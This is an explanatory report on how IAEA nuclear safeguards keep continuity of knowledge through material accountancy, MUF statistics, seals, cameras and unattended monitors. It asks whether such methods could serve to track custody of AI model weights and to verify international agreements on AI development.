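# Continuity of knowledge in nuclear safeguards as a model for tracking custody of AI model weights

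## What continuity of knowledge is, and why it is being compared with weight security

Continuity of knowledge is a term from nuclear safeguards, the system through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Roughly, it means that an inspector who has measured some material, and can show that nobody has touched it since, does not need to measure it again. People who work on the security and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently borrowed a good deal from nuclear verification. They would like to keep track of, among other things, the weights of the most capable AI models, which are the files of learned numbers needed to run them.

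An inspector weighs a steel canister of plutonium oxide in a storage vault, measures its radiation to work out how much plutonium it holds, and closes the lid with a seal no larger than a coin. Anyone with the right tools can still open the canister, but doing so leaves evidence. The inspector takes reference photos of the pattern etched on the seal, a procedure that NEI Magazine describes for the newest model. Months later, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the pictures. If they match, and nobody has cut into the canister itself, the original measurement is still valid and the inspector, in the IAEA's words, "knows that the material has not been touched".

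Inspectors rely on evidence that nothing has changed mostly because it saves time and money. Measuring nuclear material is complicated and slow, according to Sandia National Laboratories, a US laboratory that develops safeguards equipment. Inspectors also have many sites to cover. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out a little over 3,000 verification activities in the field, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That is an average of two or three activities per location per year, so nuclear material spends nearly all of its time with no inspector present.

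The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses "continuity of knowledge" in several definitions but has no entry for the term. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) describes it as following the material and knowing where it is at all times. The IAEA's definition of a seal also mentions the material's identity and integrity. Continuity of knowledge is therefore unbroken, checkable assurance that an item's identity, integrity and location remain as last verified.

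*Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, includes an exercise in which the class puts an item in a box and the instructor takes the box away for the night. The students cannot stop the instructor from trying to remove, replace or alter the item while the box is away, but they have to think of methods that would reveal any attempt.

Two kinds of work produce this assurance. Nuclear material accountancy means keeping, and independently checking, records of the amount and location of nuclear material, and of every change. Containment and surveillance covers what happens between checks. Containment is the physical structure (a canister, a vault wall) that prevents anyone from reaching or moving the material undetected, and surveillance is observation by inspectors, cameras and sensors. When a light water reactor is refuelled, which can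 take weeks, cameras and radiation detectors record the process without an inspector present (Fournier 2016, *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*).

The IAEA treats accountancy as the fundamental measure, with containment and surveillance as its complement. This makes sense because a seal can only help show that an earlier measurement still holds. Inspectors sometimes seal material they have not yet measured, to "freeze" it until they can, but the seal does not show how much is inside.

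### Who declares, who keeps the books and who checks

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Three parties carry out these safeguards.

The plant operator divides the plant into bounded material balance areas and records the nuclear material entering, leaving and present in each. It measures transfers between areas and periodically takes a physical inventory, recording any difference between the accounts and the inventory as material unaccounted for (MUF). The state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Its safeguards authority sends the IAEA accounting reports, holds operators to the accounting rules and arranges access for inspectors. The IAEA independently verifies the operator's records and the state's reports, sends statements of the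 results to the state, and reports its overall conclusions every year. It aims for "credible assurances" and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

The inspectors are looking for diversion. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, the IAEA defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices "or for purposes unknown". Removal for a purpose that nobody can establish also counts, so the IAEA does not have to find a bomb programme.

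### How much, and how soon

*Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) quotes the objective of safeguards as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The IAEA has quantified both "significant" and "timely".

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. These amounts differ from critical masses (the smallest amounts that sustain a chain reaction) because they allow for material lost in processing when making a weapon.

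Conversion time is how long it would take to turn a given material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. In estimating it, the IAEA assumes that all the necessary plants exist, the weapon-maker has already tested the processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the device are ready. The estimate excludes the time for moving the material to the plant and for final assembly.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
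|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound or mixture | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 t natural uranium) | 3–12 months |

The IAEA decides how often to check material based on a detection time, an estimate of the time available to detect a step towards a weapon, for example the time from diversion to the end of that path. Suppose each canister in the vault holds 2 kg of plutonium as oxide. Four canisters make a significant quantity, and someone who took them could turn the contents into metal parts within three weeks. An annual stocktake would find the loss, but perhaps eleven months too late. If the same plutonium were still in spent fuel, the detection time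 would be a few months, and for low enriched uranium it would be longer.

The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility has two components. The quantity component is to detect whether a significant quantity of material has gone missing between two physical inventories, including in small amounts that add up. The timeliness component is to detect whether anyone has taken a significant quantity abruptly during the year, which requires repeated checks between inventories. Continuity of knowledge makes those checks practical, because inspecting a hundred seals takes far less work than measuring a hundred canisters.

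The method seems to work well for reactors. *Nu Tools* (2021), a study of possible uses for neutrino detectors, describes how inspectors count fuel as individual items and rely on seals and cameras between counts. The safeguards experts interviewed for the study saw no gap in capability there. It also records cases in which states misused research reactors and IAEA safeguards missed it, so their assessment does not apply to every kind of site.

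The intervals also vary from state to state. The criteria the IAEA wrote between 1988 and 1995 assumed that any state might be able to convert diverted material. Inspectors now work from a plan for each state, which starts from the plausible routes to a weapon. One route might be to divert declared spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and convert the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. Inspectors may therefore visit identical canisters more often in one country than in another.

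### What a weight file is

Training an AI model consists of adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. Those numbers are the weights, and developers store them as ordinary computer files. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, describes them as the learnable parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". For a sense of size, assume a model with 1 trillion parameters stored at one byte each:

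$$10^{12}\ \text{parameters} \times 1\ \text{byte} = 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 1\ \text{terabyte}$$

At two bytes each it would be 2 terabytes. Either fits on a single drive that anyone can buy.

A file's cryptographic hash is the closest thing it has to the etched pattern on a seal. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit of the file gives an entirely different one. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A custodian who records the hash today, recomputes it in six months and gets the same result can be sure, for all practical purposes, that the file is identical down to the last bit, which is far more precise than any measurement of plutonium.

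*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) suggests including a hash of the weights with each run of a model, so that users can tell that the same model is in use over time. The paper notes that this works when the provider reports the hash honestly. A hash is also evidence only about the copy it was computed from. Under the definition above, it establishes identity and integrity but not place.

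### Why anyone would steal one

Weights are the product of everything a developer has spent on research, data and computing. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a rival state that stole them could erase what may be years of technological advantage and worsen a race between countries. Theft also removes a layer of protection for everyone else. Many of the limits on what a deployed model will do are built into the weights or closely coupled layers, and a thief with the file can remove those limits and pass on an unrestricted version.

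Governments have started to treat weights as controlled goods. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces this to a US rule of January 2025, the first to place weights under export control. The rule covered closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights, that were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. A later US government letter required a licence for any transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world.

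Keeping weights in custody is at least plausible, because a developer can hold them on a small number of secured servers. RAND contrasts them with algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model, which leak through conversations, documents and glimpses of a screen.

### Two different adversaries

Most existing comparisons between nuclear safeguards and AI are not about weights. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) likens AI training to uranium enrichment and chips to uranium, as the scarce input that governments could regulate. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) also looks at hardware and concludes that, with certain preparations, the main foreseeable difficulties would be ones that arms control has managed before. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compares chip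 registries to material accountancy and argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, on the IAEA model, because making it tamper-proof is unrealistic.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that an inspector can verify nuclear material without being as capable as the people under inspection, but cannot count on this when verifying what an AI system can do. That objection applies much less to custody of weights, because checking a hash or a seal on a server takes no understanding of what the model can do.

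The more awkward difference is that the IAEA treats the owner as the suspect. Its list of concealment methods includes falsifying records, tampering with seals and cameras, borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. These are things done by a state or an operator, which has access to the building and controls the records. Theft by an outsider appears in the accounting system only as one possible cause of an entry called "other loss", alongside accidents. The state is responsible for keeping thieves out, through its rules on physical protection.

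Weight security mostly treats the developer as the party to protect and a thief as the adversary. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, summarises the range of attackers as running from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations, with 38 distinct ways of attacking. This is closer to guarding a nuclear site than to inspecting one. A developer looking for a thief can usually begin by trusting its own records, provided the thief has not altered them. Much of the apparatus of continuity of knowledge exists because a nuclear inspector cannot begin by trusting the records of the party under inspection.

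The two problems overlap in places. A dishonest employee who steals weights already has some of the owner's access. And if states ever agreed to limit what they do with advanced models, each would want evidence about the others' developers, so the developers themselves would be under suspicion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights at a small number of physical sites, with security that another party can verify and that protects against insiders. This is quite similar to a safeguards arrangement, with a data centre in place of the vault.

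Plutonium and model weights differ in what a theft leaves behind. When someone takes plutonium from a canister, the canister holds less than before, and both the account and the seal depend on that. When someone copies a weight file, the original stays where it was, with the same size and hash. It is therefore unclear whether weights can be accounted for at all.

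## Keeping the account: records, inventories and material unaccounted for

A nuclear material account is similar to stock control in a warehouse. The operator records what comes in and goes out, calculates what should be there, and periodically checks the actual stock. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares it to financial accounting and stock control, but warns of "vast differences". Probably the largest is that a bank balance is exact, whereas most entries for plutonium powder or solution are measurements with some error. Accounting for model weights in the same way would mean adopting a method whose rules exist largely to cope with those errors.

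### Boundaries, batches and the ledger

Nuclear material is accounted for within defined boundaries called material balance areas. Under the IAEA's rules, the operator must be able to determine how much material is in every transfer into or out of an area, and how much is inside whenever necessary. Most facilities form a single area, but large plants may need several, partly because the size of an area should depend on how accurately the operator can close its balance. A state can also ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, which presumably lets inspectors check what enters and leaves the step without studying it.

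Operators measure material at key measurement points, where it appears in a form they can measure. At a fuel plant these might be the receiving bay, the store for finished fuel and the point where waste leaves. The state generally has to report material that crosses the boundary, but not material that moves inside it.

The unit of the account is the batch, a portion of material that a single set of measurements describes, such as one canister, several similar canisters or a tank of solution. The ledger lists plutonium in grams. Each entry records an inventory change, and some changes involve no movement of material. For example, a reactor makes plutonium and uses up uranium. Plutonium-241 also decays, with a half-life of about 14 years, so an untouched canister holds slightly less plutonium every year, and the operator has to record the loss. The ledger also covers accidents and "measured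 discards", material the operator has measured and then disposed of in a form unfit for further nuclear use.

The plant that ships nuclear material and the plant that receives it may measure different amounts. The receiver first records the shipper's figure. If the shipper declared 100 kg in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the receiver records a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kg and corrects its books. The IAEA tracks these differences over time because someone could remove material between the two measurements.

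### Closing the balance

The operator takes a physical inventory, usually once a year. At a large plant this takes about a week, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, because staff have to clean out the process equipment, measure the material and sort out discrepancies. The time between two inventories is the material balance period. At the end of it, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for:

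$$\text{MUF} = PB + X - Y - PE$$

Here *PB* is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, *X* is everything added, *Y* is everything removed, and *PE* is the physical inventory at the end. The first three terms together give the book inventory, the amount that should be present.

Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium oxide starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 980 kg. Its books show 520 kg, but staff find 517 kg.

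$$500 + 1{,}000 - 980 - 517 = 3\ \text{kg}$$

The state passes the results to the IAEA in three kinds of accounting report.

| Report | Contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory change report | Each change, by batch, with its date and the areas involved | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred or the operator established it |
| Material balance report | Opening inventory, changes, book inventory, closing inventory and MUF | 30 days after the physical inventory |
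| Physical inventory listing | Every batch present, listed separately | Attached to the material balance report |

As long as an area remains under safeguards, the state must submit a material balance report for it, even if it held no nuclear material throughout the period.

These deadlines are long compared with the conversion times the IAEA assumes. A canister of plutonium oxide that leaves a plant on 1 March might not appear in a report until 30 April, but someone could turn the oxide into metal parts in one to three weeks. Some operators therefore also send "mailbox declarations". They submit agreed data, sometimes daily, to a secure electronic mailbox, so they have to commit to their figures before they know whether anyone will check them. Inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to compare the data with what they find at the plant.

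### What a difference of 3 kg means

Little can be concluded from the 3 kg alone, because powder sticks to the inside of process equipment, where it is known as hold-up, and scrap and waste are hard to measure. The IAEA says that MUF is not in itself a sign of diversion, but it does give an estimate of how much material might have been available to divert.

To judge a MUF, one needs to know how large the measurement errors are. The IAEA has a table of the uncertainty it expects when a plant closes its balance, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. The expected standard deviation is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing (which separates plutonium from spent fuel), 4% for a separate scrap store and 25% for a waste store.

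For the fuel plant, 0.5% of the 1,000 kg throughput gives a standard deviation (σ) of 5 kg. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the result, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence, is:

$$3 \pm 10\ \text{kg, or } -7 \text{ to } 13\ \text{kg}$$

This interval includes both zero and 8 kg, a significant quantity of plutonium. The balance therefore cannot show whether the plant has lost nothing or is missing enough plutonium for a bomb.

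The IAEA checks whether the MUF falls outside a band around zero, typically two or three standard deviations wide on each side. Narrowing the band catches more real losses but causes more false alarms. According to Kuperman and colleagues, an expert group that advises the IAEA has recommended at least a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5% of the time.

The fuel plant falls well short of this for a single significant quantity. Suppose inspectors look only for losses, and set the alarm so that an honest plant triggers it 5% of the time. With normally distributed errors, the threshold is 1.645σ, or 8.2 kg. If 8 kg is really missing, the alarm goes off only about 48% of the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the true loss has to be a further 1.645σ above the threshold:

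$$E = 1.645\sigma + 1.645\sigma = 3.29\sigma \approx 16.5\ \text{kg}$$

This is roughly two significant quantities. Without accepting more false alarms, the only ways to reduce it are to measure better or to process less material between inventories.

### Items and bulk material

Most of this difficulty disappears when the material consists of separate, identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies or closed drums, because staff can count them and read their serial numbers. MUF should be zero for an area that holds only items, and the IAEA regards any other figure as a problem to investigate, which may be a bookkeeping mistake.

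Bulk material is loose powder, liquid or gas, or many small pieces, such as fuel pellets, that nobody identifies individually. The IAEA expects a nonzero MUF for bulk material, and a bulk plant that reported exactly zero every year would be rather suspicious. The MUF can also be negative, when the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities, while conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants handle bulk material. Many plants handle both items and bulk material, and can put their stores of finished fuel in a separate material balance area so that uncertainty from the process line does not affect the accounting for that fuel.

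Even item accounting gives an exact figure only for the number of items. Operators typically estimate the plutonium in spent fuel from the reactor's power records, so the recorded amount can be somewhat wrong even when an assembly is present and correctly labelled. An item can also be present with part of its contents missing. Inspectors therefore check that items are intact, often using seals, and measure some of them.

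### How many canisters to measure

The IAEA's main yearly check, the physical inventory verification, takes place during or soon after the operator's stocktake. Inspectors compare the ledger with shipping documents and laboratory records, and calculate the book inventory themselves. They then measure a random sample of the items on the operator's list.

The size of the sample depends on how many items a diverter would have to tamper with. The formula is:

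$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

*N* is the number of similar items, *n* is the number to check, and *β* is the chance inspectors are willing to accept of missing the diversion. *D* is the smallest number of items someone would have to empty to obtain the goal amount. It equals the goal amount divided by the average content of an item, rounded up.

If inspectors check a fraction *n/N* of the items, they miss any given emptied item with a probability of about 1 − *n/N*, and all *D* of them with a probability of about (1 − *n/N*)<sup>*D*</sup>. Setting this second probability equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

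Take a vault with 200 canisters, each declared to hold 2 kg of plutonium. A diverter who wants 8 kg has to empty at least four, so *D* = 4. For a 90% chance of detection, *β* is 0.1:

$$n = 200\left(1 - 0.1^{1/4}\right) = 87.5, \text{ rounded up to } 88$$

A 50% chance requires 32 canisters, and a 20% chance, the lowest of the IAEA's three common levels, requires 11. Going from 50% to 90% nearly triples the number of canisters.

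The formula assumes that any measurement of an emptied canister will reveal the problem. A more patient diverter might take 100 g from each of 80 canisters. With 80 altered canisters among the 200, the formula gives a sample of only 6 for a 90% chance of detection, but inspectors now need a method precise enough to show that a canister is 5% short. Nuclear Engineering International gives an uncertainty of 1–10% for instruments that read radiation from outside the canister, and 0.1–1% for laboratory analysis of a sample. Inspectors therefore check many items quickly to find empty ones and measure a few precisely to find small shortfalls.

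### Fast and slow losses

The IAEA distinguishes between abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, in which someone takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period. For plutonium, a protracted diversion could mean taking about 150 g a week for a year, and the loss may only show up when the operator closes the balance.

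A diverter could also spread the loss over many years. CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese citizens' group that monitors nuclear power, points out that a MUF below one significant quantity each year might exceed one over several years. The IAEA keeps a cumulative total for this reason, but its usefulness depends on the kind of measurement error. Suppose someone takes 4 kg a year from the fuel plant for ten years. If each year's error is independent, the standard deviation of the total grows to 5 × √10, or about 16 kg, and the missing 40 kg stands out. If an instrument is always off in the same direction, the error could grow to 50 kg and hide the whole loss.

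### Two ways to hide a loss in the accounts

Suppose the operator of the fuel plant secretly removes 8 kg just before the stocktake, leaving 509 kg instead of 517 kg.

The operator could report the 509 kg truthfully, which raises the MUF from 3 kg to 11 kg, and hope that inspectors put it down to measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. Inspectors check for it with a statistical test on the MUF, and here 11 kg falls just outside the two-standard-deviation limit of 10 kg. The operator could bring the figure back to 3 kg by claiming to have discarded an extra 8 kg as waste, so inspectors also need to verify discards.

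The other option is to leave the records alone and declare 517 kg. The MUF stays at 3 kg, but the records are now false. This is called diversion into D, where D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors' (not the number of emptied items in the sampling formula). Inspectors can detect it only by measuring the containers and comparing the results with the declared values.

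Inspectors can also recalculate the balance from their own measurements. In this example they would get 11 kg, apart from their own measurement error, whether the operator used one method or split the loss and hid 4 kg by each.

### Large plants and their critics

The errors grow with the amount of material a plant handles. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the alarm is set to a 5% false alarm rate, a loss of 8 kg would trigger it about 6% of the time, so the test is almost useless for detecting a loss of that size.

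Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990. Lyman (2005) returns to it in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and finds little had improved. Miller's estimate for Japan's Rokkasho plant was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, using the 3.29σ formula and yearly inventories. The IAEA had for a time used this kind of figure as a relaxed goal, based on what instruments could detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that this lowered the standard to fit the safeguards. They also describe the dilemma it creates for inspectors, who may raise a false alarm if they report a possible diversion but may miss the deadline for timely warning if they wait.

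Lyman's cases show how long a discrepancy can last. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994, apparently because powder had built up inside the equipment. The operator could measure this hold-up in place only to within about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity even if the measured hold-up matched the MUF. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment, but the operator resisted until a campaign group publicised the dispute. The clean-out and new equipment cost $100 million, and by November 1996 the operator had reduced the MUF to under 10 kg.

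In January 2003, Japan admitted to a cumulative shipper/receiver difference of 206 kg at the nearby reprocessing plant. It later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the fuel's metal cladding, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these figures so precisely.

More frequent balances would help in principle. If the 8,000 kg plant closed its balance weekly, each balance would cover about 154 kg of throughput, and 3.29 times 1% of that is only 5 kg. But a full inventory takes about a week, so near-real-time accountancy has to rely on measurements or estimates of material still in the pipes and tanks, which add their own errors.

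Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant shows how late near-real-time accountancy can reveal a leak. The plant's operator and European inspectors had described its system as fully operational in 2001. In 2005 the operator discovered a leak of dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The accounts provided the first warning, through an unusual shipper/receiver difference, but only about eight months after the leak began.

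The IAEA acknowledged the measurement problem at Tokai but remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. It was working with Japan on better techniques and expected the corrected amounts to agree with its own verification data. This response does not answer the statistical argument, and the IAEA itself accepts that the chance of detecting diversion into MUF is low when the uncertainty is large. However, Lyman does not report that any of these discrepancies turned out to be a diversion.

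The critics seem to be right about the limits of what a material balance can show at a large bulk plant, but whether safeguards as a whole fail there depends on the other evidence. According to CNIC, the Japanese government answers that inspectors also have surveillance and seals. Kuperman and colleagues agree that these are useful, but note that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks for cameras and seals to cover them all.

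## Sealing and watching material between inspections

Seals and cameras are most useful where nuclear material stays in one place, such as a vault of plutonium canisters or a pond of spent reactor fuel. The equipment ranges from a loop of wire with a metal cap to networks of cameras and radiation detectors that send data to IAEA headquarters in Vienna.

### The three parts of a sealing system

Someone could cut through the wall of a canister without touching its seal. The IAEA therefore defines a sealing system as the container, the means of attaching the seal (usually a wire or cable) and the seal itself, and inspectors have to examine all three. On a canister in the vault, they would check the surface and welds, follow the wire along its whole length, and confirm that the seal is undamaged and is the one they attached. Without that last check, an operator could break the seal and fit a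 new one of the same type undetected.

The container can be the hardest part to examine. A cask of spent fuel can weigh more than 100 tonnes, so inspectors cannot easily look underneath it. One solution is to attach another seal between the cask and an immovable object. If that seal is intact, the cask has not moved and nobody needs to lift it. Inspectors can also scan a cask with a laser, as they did in Canada in 2024, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

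Inspectors also seal the IAEA's own monitoring equipment, according to the agency's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), since a reading is of little use if someone could have tampered with the instrument.

### The metal cap seal and its successor

A passive seal has no electronics. The IAEA's standard one dates from the 1960s and consists of a copper and brass cap that snaps onto a base. Each seal has a number, and random scratches and smears of solder inside the cap make it unique. Inspectors record these markings before they use the seal. At the vault, an inspector passes a wire through the fastening on the canister's lid, threads it between the cap and the base, and snaps the two parts together.

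At the next check, the inspector examines the wire and the canister, cuts the wire, and replaces the seal. The inspector takes the old seal back to Vienna, where headquarters staff compare the inside of its cap with the earlier image, so each seal can be used only once.

The design is cheap, and inspectors can attach or remove it quickly, which limits their exposure to radiation. Its main disadvantage is that nobody finds out a seal is counterfeit until after the inspector has left the plant. Comparing scratches by eye is also a lot of work with about 20,000 seals a year, the IAEA's 2011 figure.

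The successor, the field verifiable passive seal, is made of aluminium and polycarbonate. According to the IAEA (2022), inspectors can fit it without tools, and it needs no battery or maintenance. They check its etched pattern on site with a handheld device, so an intact seal can presumably stay in place. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, expected field checks to make inspectors' work more timely, and NEI Magazine gives cost as another reason for the change. A new design also makes sense because potential cheats have had half a century to study the old one. In mid-2025 the IAEA was still gradually replacing the old seals.

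Other passive seals suit particular conditions:

- One type replaces the wire with a loop of many plastic optical fibres, whose ends form a random pattern inside the seal. An inspector shines a light into the loop and compares a picture of the pattern with one taken at installation.
- For containers under water, the IAEA uses a bolt with randomly arranged metal discs inside. Inspectors identify it by the way it reflects ultrasound, and a part inside breaks if anyone tries to remove it. These bolts can last for decades.
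- Adhesive seals are only for jobs of 24 hours or less, such as protecting something overnight.

### Electronic seals

An active seal contains a battery and electronics that monitor the loop continuously. The electronic optical sealing system, which the IAEA introduced to replace a design from the late 1970s, sends a pulse of light around a fibre-optic cable about every 125 milliseconds. The seal records the date, time and duration of every opening. The fibre is 9 micrometres across, and in 2011 the IAEA knew of no way to splice it between two pulses.

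The seal uses stored cryptographic keys to encrypt its data, prove where the data came from and check that commands come from an authorised user. An inspector closes the cable, which can be over a kilometre long, around whatever needs sealing. At later visits, the inspector reads the log with a dedicated reader. The main batteries last two years, and IAEA staff can change them without opening the inner housing. The IAEA can reuse the seal elsewhere when the job is over.

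If anyone opens or drills into the housing, switches and a layer of fine wire detect it and the seal erases its keys. The seal is then unusable, and whoever opened it cannot use the keys to forge a log that shows no tampering. A backup battery that lasts about ten years powers the detection and erasure.

These seals are particularly useful on things operators must open regularly. An inspector who finds a cut wire on a metal seal knows only that someone cut it since the last visit. An electronic log might show that the loop was open from 09:10 to 11:40 on 14 March, which the inspector can check against the operator's records.

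Operators can also attach these seals themselves, as long as an inspector verifies them before anyone removes them. This could save inspectors a lot of time at places like Sweden's planned spent fuel repository, where sealing is expected to happen roughly daily for decades, according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017).

A newer model, the active universal asymmetric seal, has started to replace this one. By mid-2025 the IAEA had installed it at eight facilities in four states and had finished designing a wireless version.

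### Cameras

A surveillance camera has to cover the whole area of interest. The IAEA sets the interval between pictures well below the shortest time in which someone could remove an item, and requires at least two images of any item that moves so that reviewers can tell its direction.

Suppose carrying a cask out of view takes at least 30 minutes. A camera that takes an image every 20 minutes might photograph the cask only once. If it took an image every 10 minutes, it would photograph the cask at least three times and produce about 13,000 images in three months. The memory card in one older model held up to 150,000 images, enough for nearly three years at that rate but less than two days at one image per second.

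Some cameras also take a picture when they detect a change in the scene, and others do so when they receive a signal from a neutron detector or an electronic seal. They can then take routine images less often, but they could miss an event if the trigger fails.

Surveillance works best in places where little happens. In a storage pond, a crane carrying a cask is easy to spot, but in a busy process area many ordinary movements could look like a removal. Cameras also need light. If the lights fail, even a working camera produces inconclusive images, so the IAEA developed battery-powered backup lamps.

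A camera can show when a cask left the pond, but not how much plutonium was inside or whether the operator had replaced some of the fuel with dummies before the cask came into view.

### Authentication, encryption and equipment failure

The images may stay for months in a building owned by the inspected party, or travel over communication links that the IAEA does not control. Authentication lets the IAEA check that data came from a particular instrument and that nobody has changed them. Encryption prevents unauthorised people from reading the data, which protects states' confidential information.

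The IAEA's newer cameras use public-key cryptography. In a typical scheme, the camera computes a hash of each image, much like the hash of a weight file, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create a valid one for an altered image, so the cameras are also easier to share with states or other inspectorates.

However, a signature only protects an image after the camera has taken it. It cannot reveal that someone has put a false scene in front of the lens, and in 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to counter this kind of tampering. Valid signatures on the images that arrive also do not prove that the camera was working the rest of the time.

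The IAEA therefore also collects state-of-health data, which indicate whether equipment is working or shows signs of tampering. Suppose a camera in the plutonium vault fails the day after a quarterly visit. If nobody checks it until the next visit, the gap is about three months, much longer than the one to three weeks that the IAEA assumes it would take to convert plutonium oxide into metal parts. If the camera sends a status message every day, the IAEA could learn of the failure by the next day and send a technician.

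Failures seem to be rare. For the year to June 2025, the IAEA reports availability above 99.9% for its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended measuring systems. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of failures to uses, so the figure does not show how long any failure lasted or whether it happened where the material would be hard to measure again.

### Unattended radiation monitors

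Radiation detectors can detect some of what cameras miss. The IAEA has many types that run without an inspector present. They are especially useful at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design that operators refuel while the reactor is running, so there is no shutdown during which inspectors could watch all the fuel come out.

At these reactors, one monitor detects neutrons and gamma rays as fuel bundles leave the core. Another counts the bundles on their way to the storage pond and records their direction. Others check that no spent fuel leaves through ports outside the normal route. If the first monitor records eight bundles and the second only six, inspectors know to investigate the route between the two monitors.

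Some detectors can also distinguish between kinds of material. At reactors that use plutonium fuel, monitors along the transfer route combine neutron and gamma readings to tell fresh fuel from spent fuel. Another instrument monitors research reactors, some of which states have misused in the past. It measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water, and the IAEA uses these readings to calculate the reactor's power and check whether it could have made substantial amounts of undeclared material.

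A few unattended systems measure the amount of material directly. According to the IAEA, one design for canisters of plutonium powder is accurate to better than 0.85% for 5–16 kg of plutonium, an error of less than 85 g for a canister holding 10 kg. In an earlier version, neutrons from the canister trigger a camera that photographs its identification number, which links the measurement to that canister. Such equipment comes much closer to a full inspection than a camera does, but it has to be built into the plant's handling system.

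### Sending data to Vienna and matching it with declarations

If the state agrees, equipment can send its data to headquarters or a regional office, so inspectors do not have to travel to collect it. The IAEA can also plan visits around what the data shows. The equipment keeps copies in case the link fails.

Remote transmission is also useful when inspectors cannot reach a site. The IAEA says that remote data collection and its other monitoring equipment play a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has limited access. Transfers of spent fuel from three Ukrainian power plants to a central store at Chornobyl, suspended in 2022, have resumed. Safeguards at the store rely on unattended monitoring with remote transmission.

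Inspectors still have to review the data. The IAEA's review software decrypts images, checks that they are authentic and picks out those in which the scene has changed, so inspectors can concentrate on, say, a few hundred images out of 13,000. The IAEA has recently started to use deep learning, a form of AI, for this work. By mid-2025 it had authorised the method at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It reports that the method has substantially reduced review time, but does not give an error rate. A missed movement would matter much more than a false alarm, which takes an inspector a few minutes to check.

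Inspectors then compare the recorded events with the operator's declarations. Suppose the operator declares that a cask left the pond at 14:00. The camera should show the cask, the radiation monitor at the gate should register spent fuel, and the log of any electronic seal on the route should show an opening at about the same time. Inspectors need an explanation for any recorded movement that was not declared and any declared movement that no instrument recorded.

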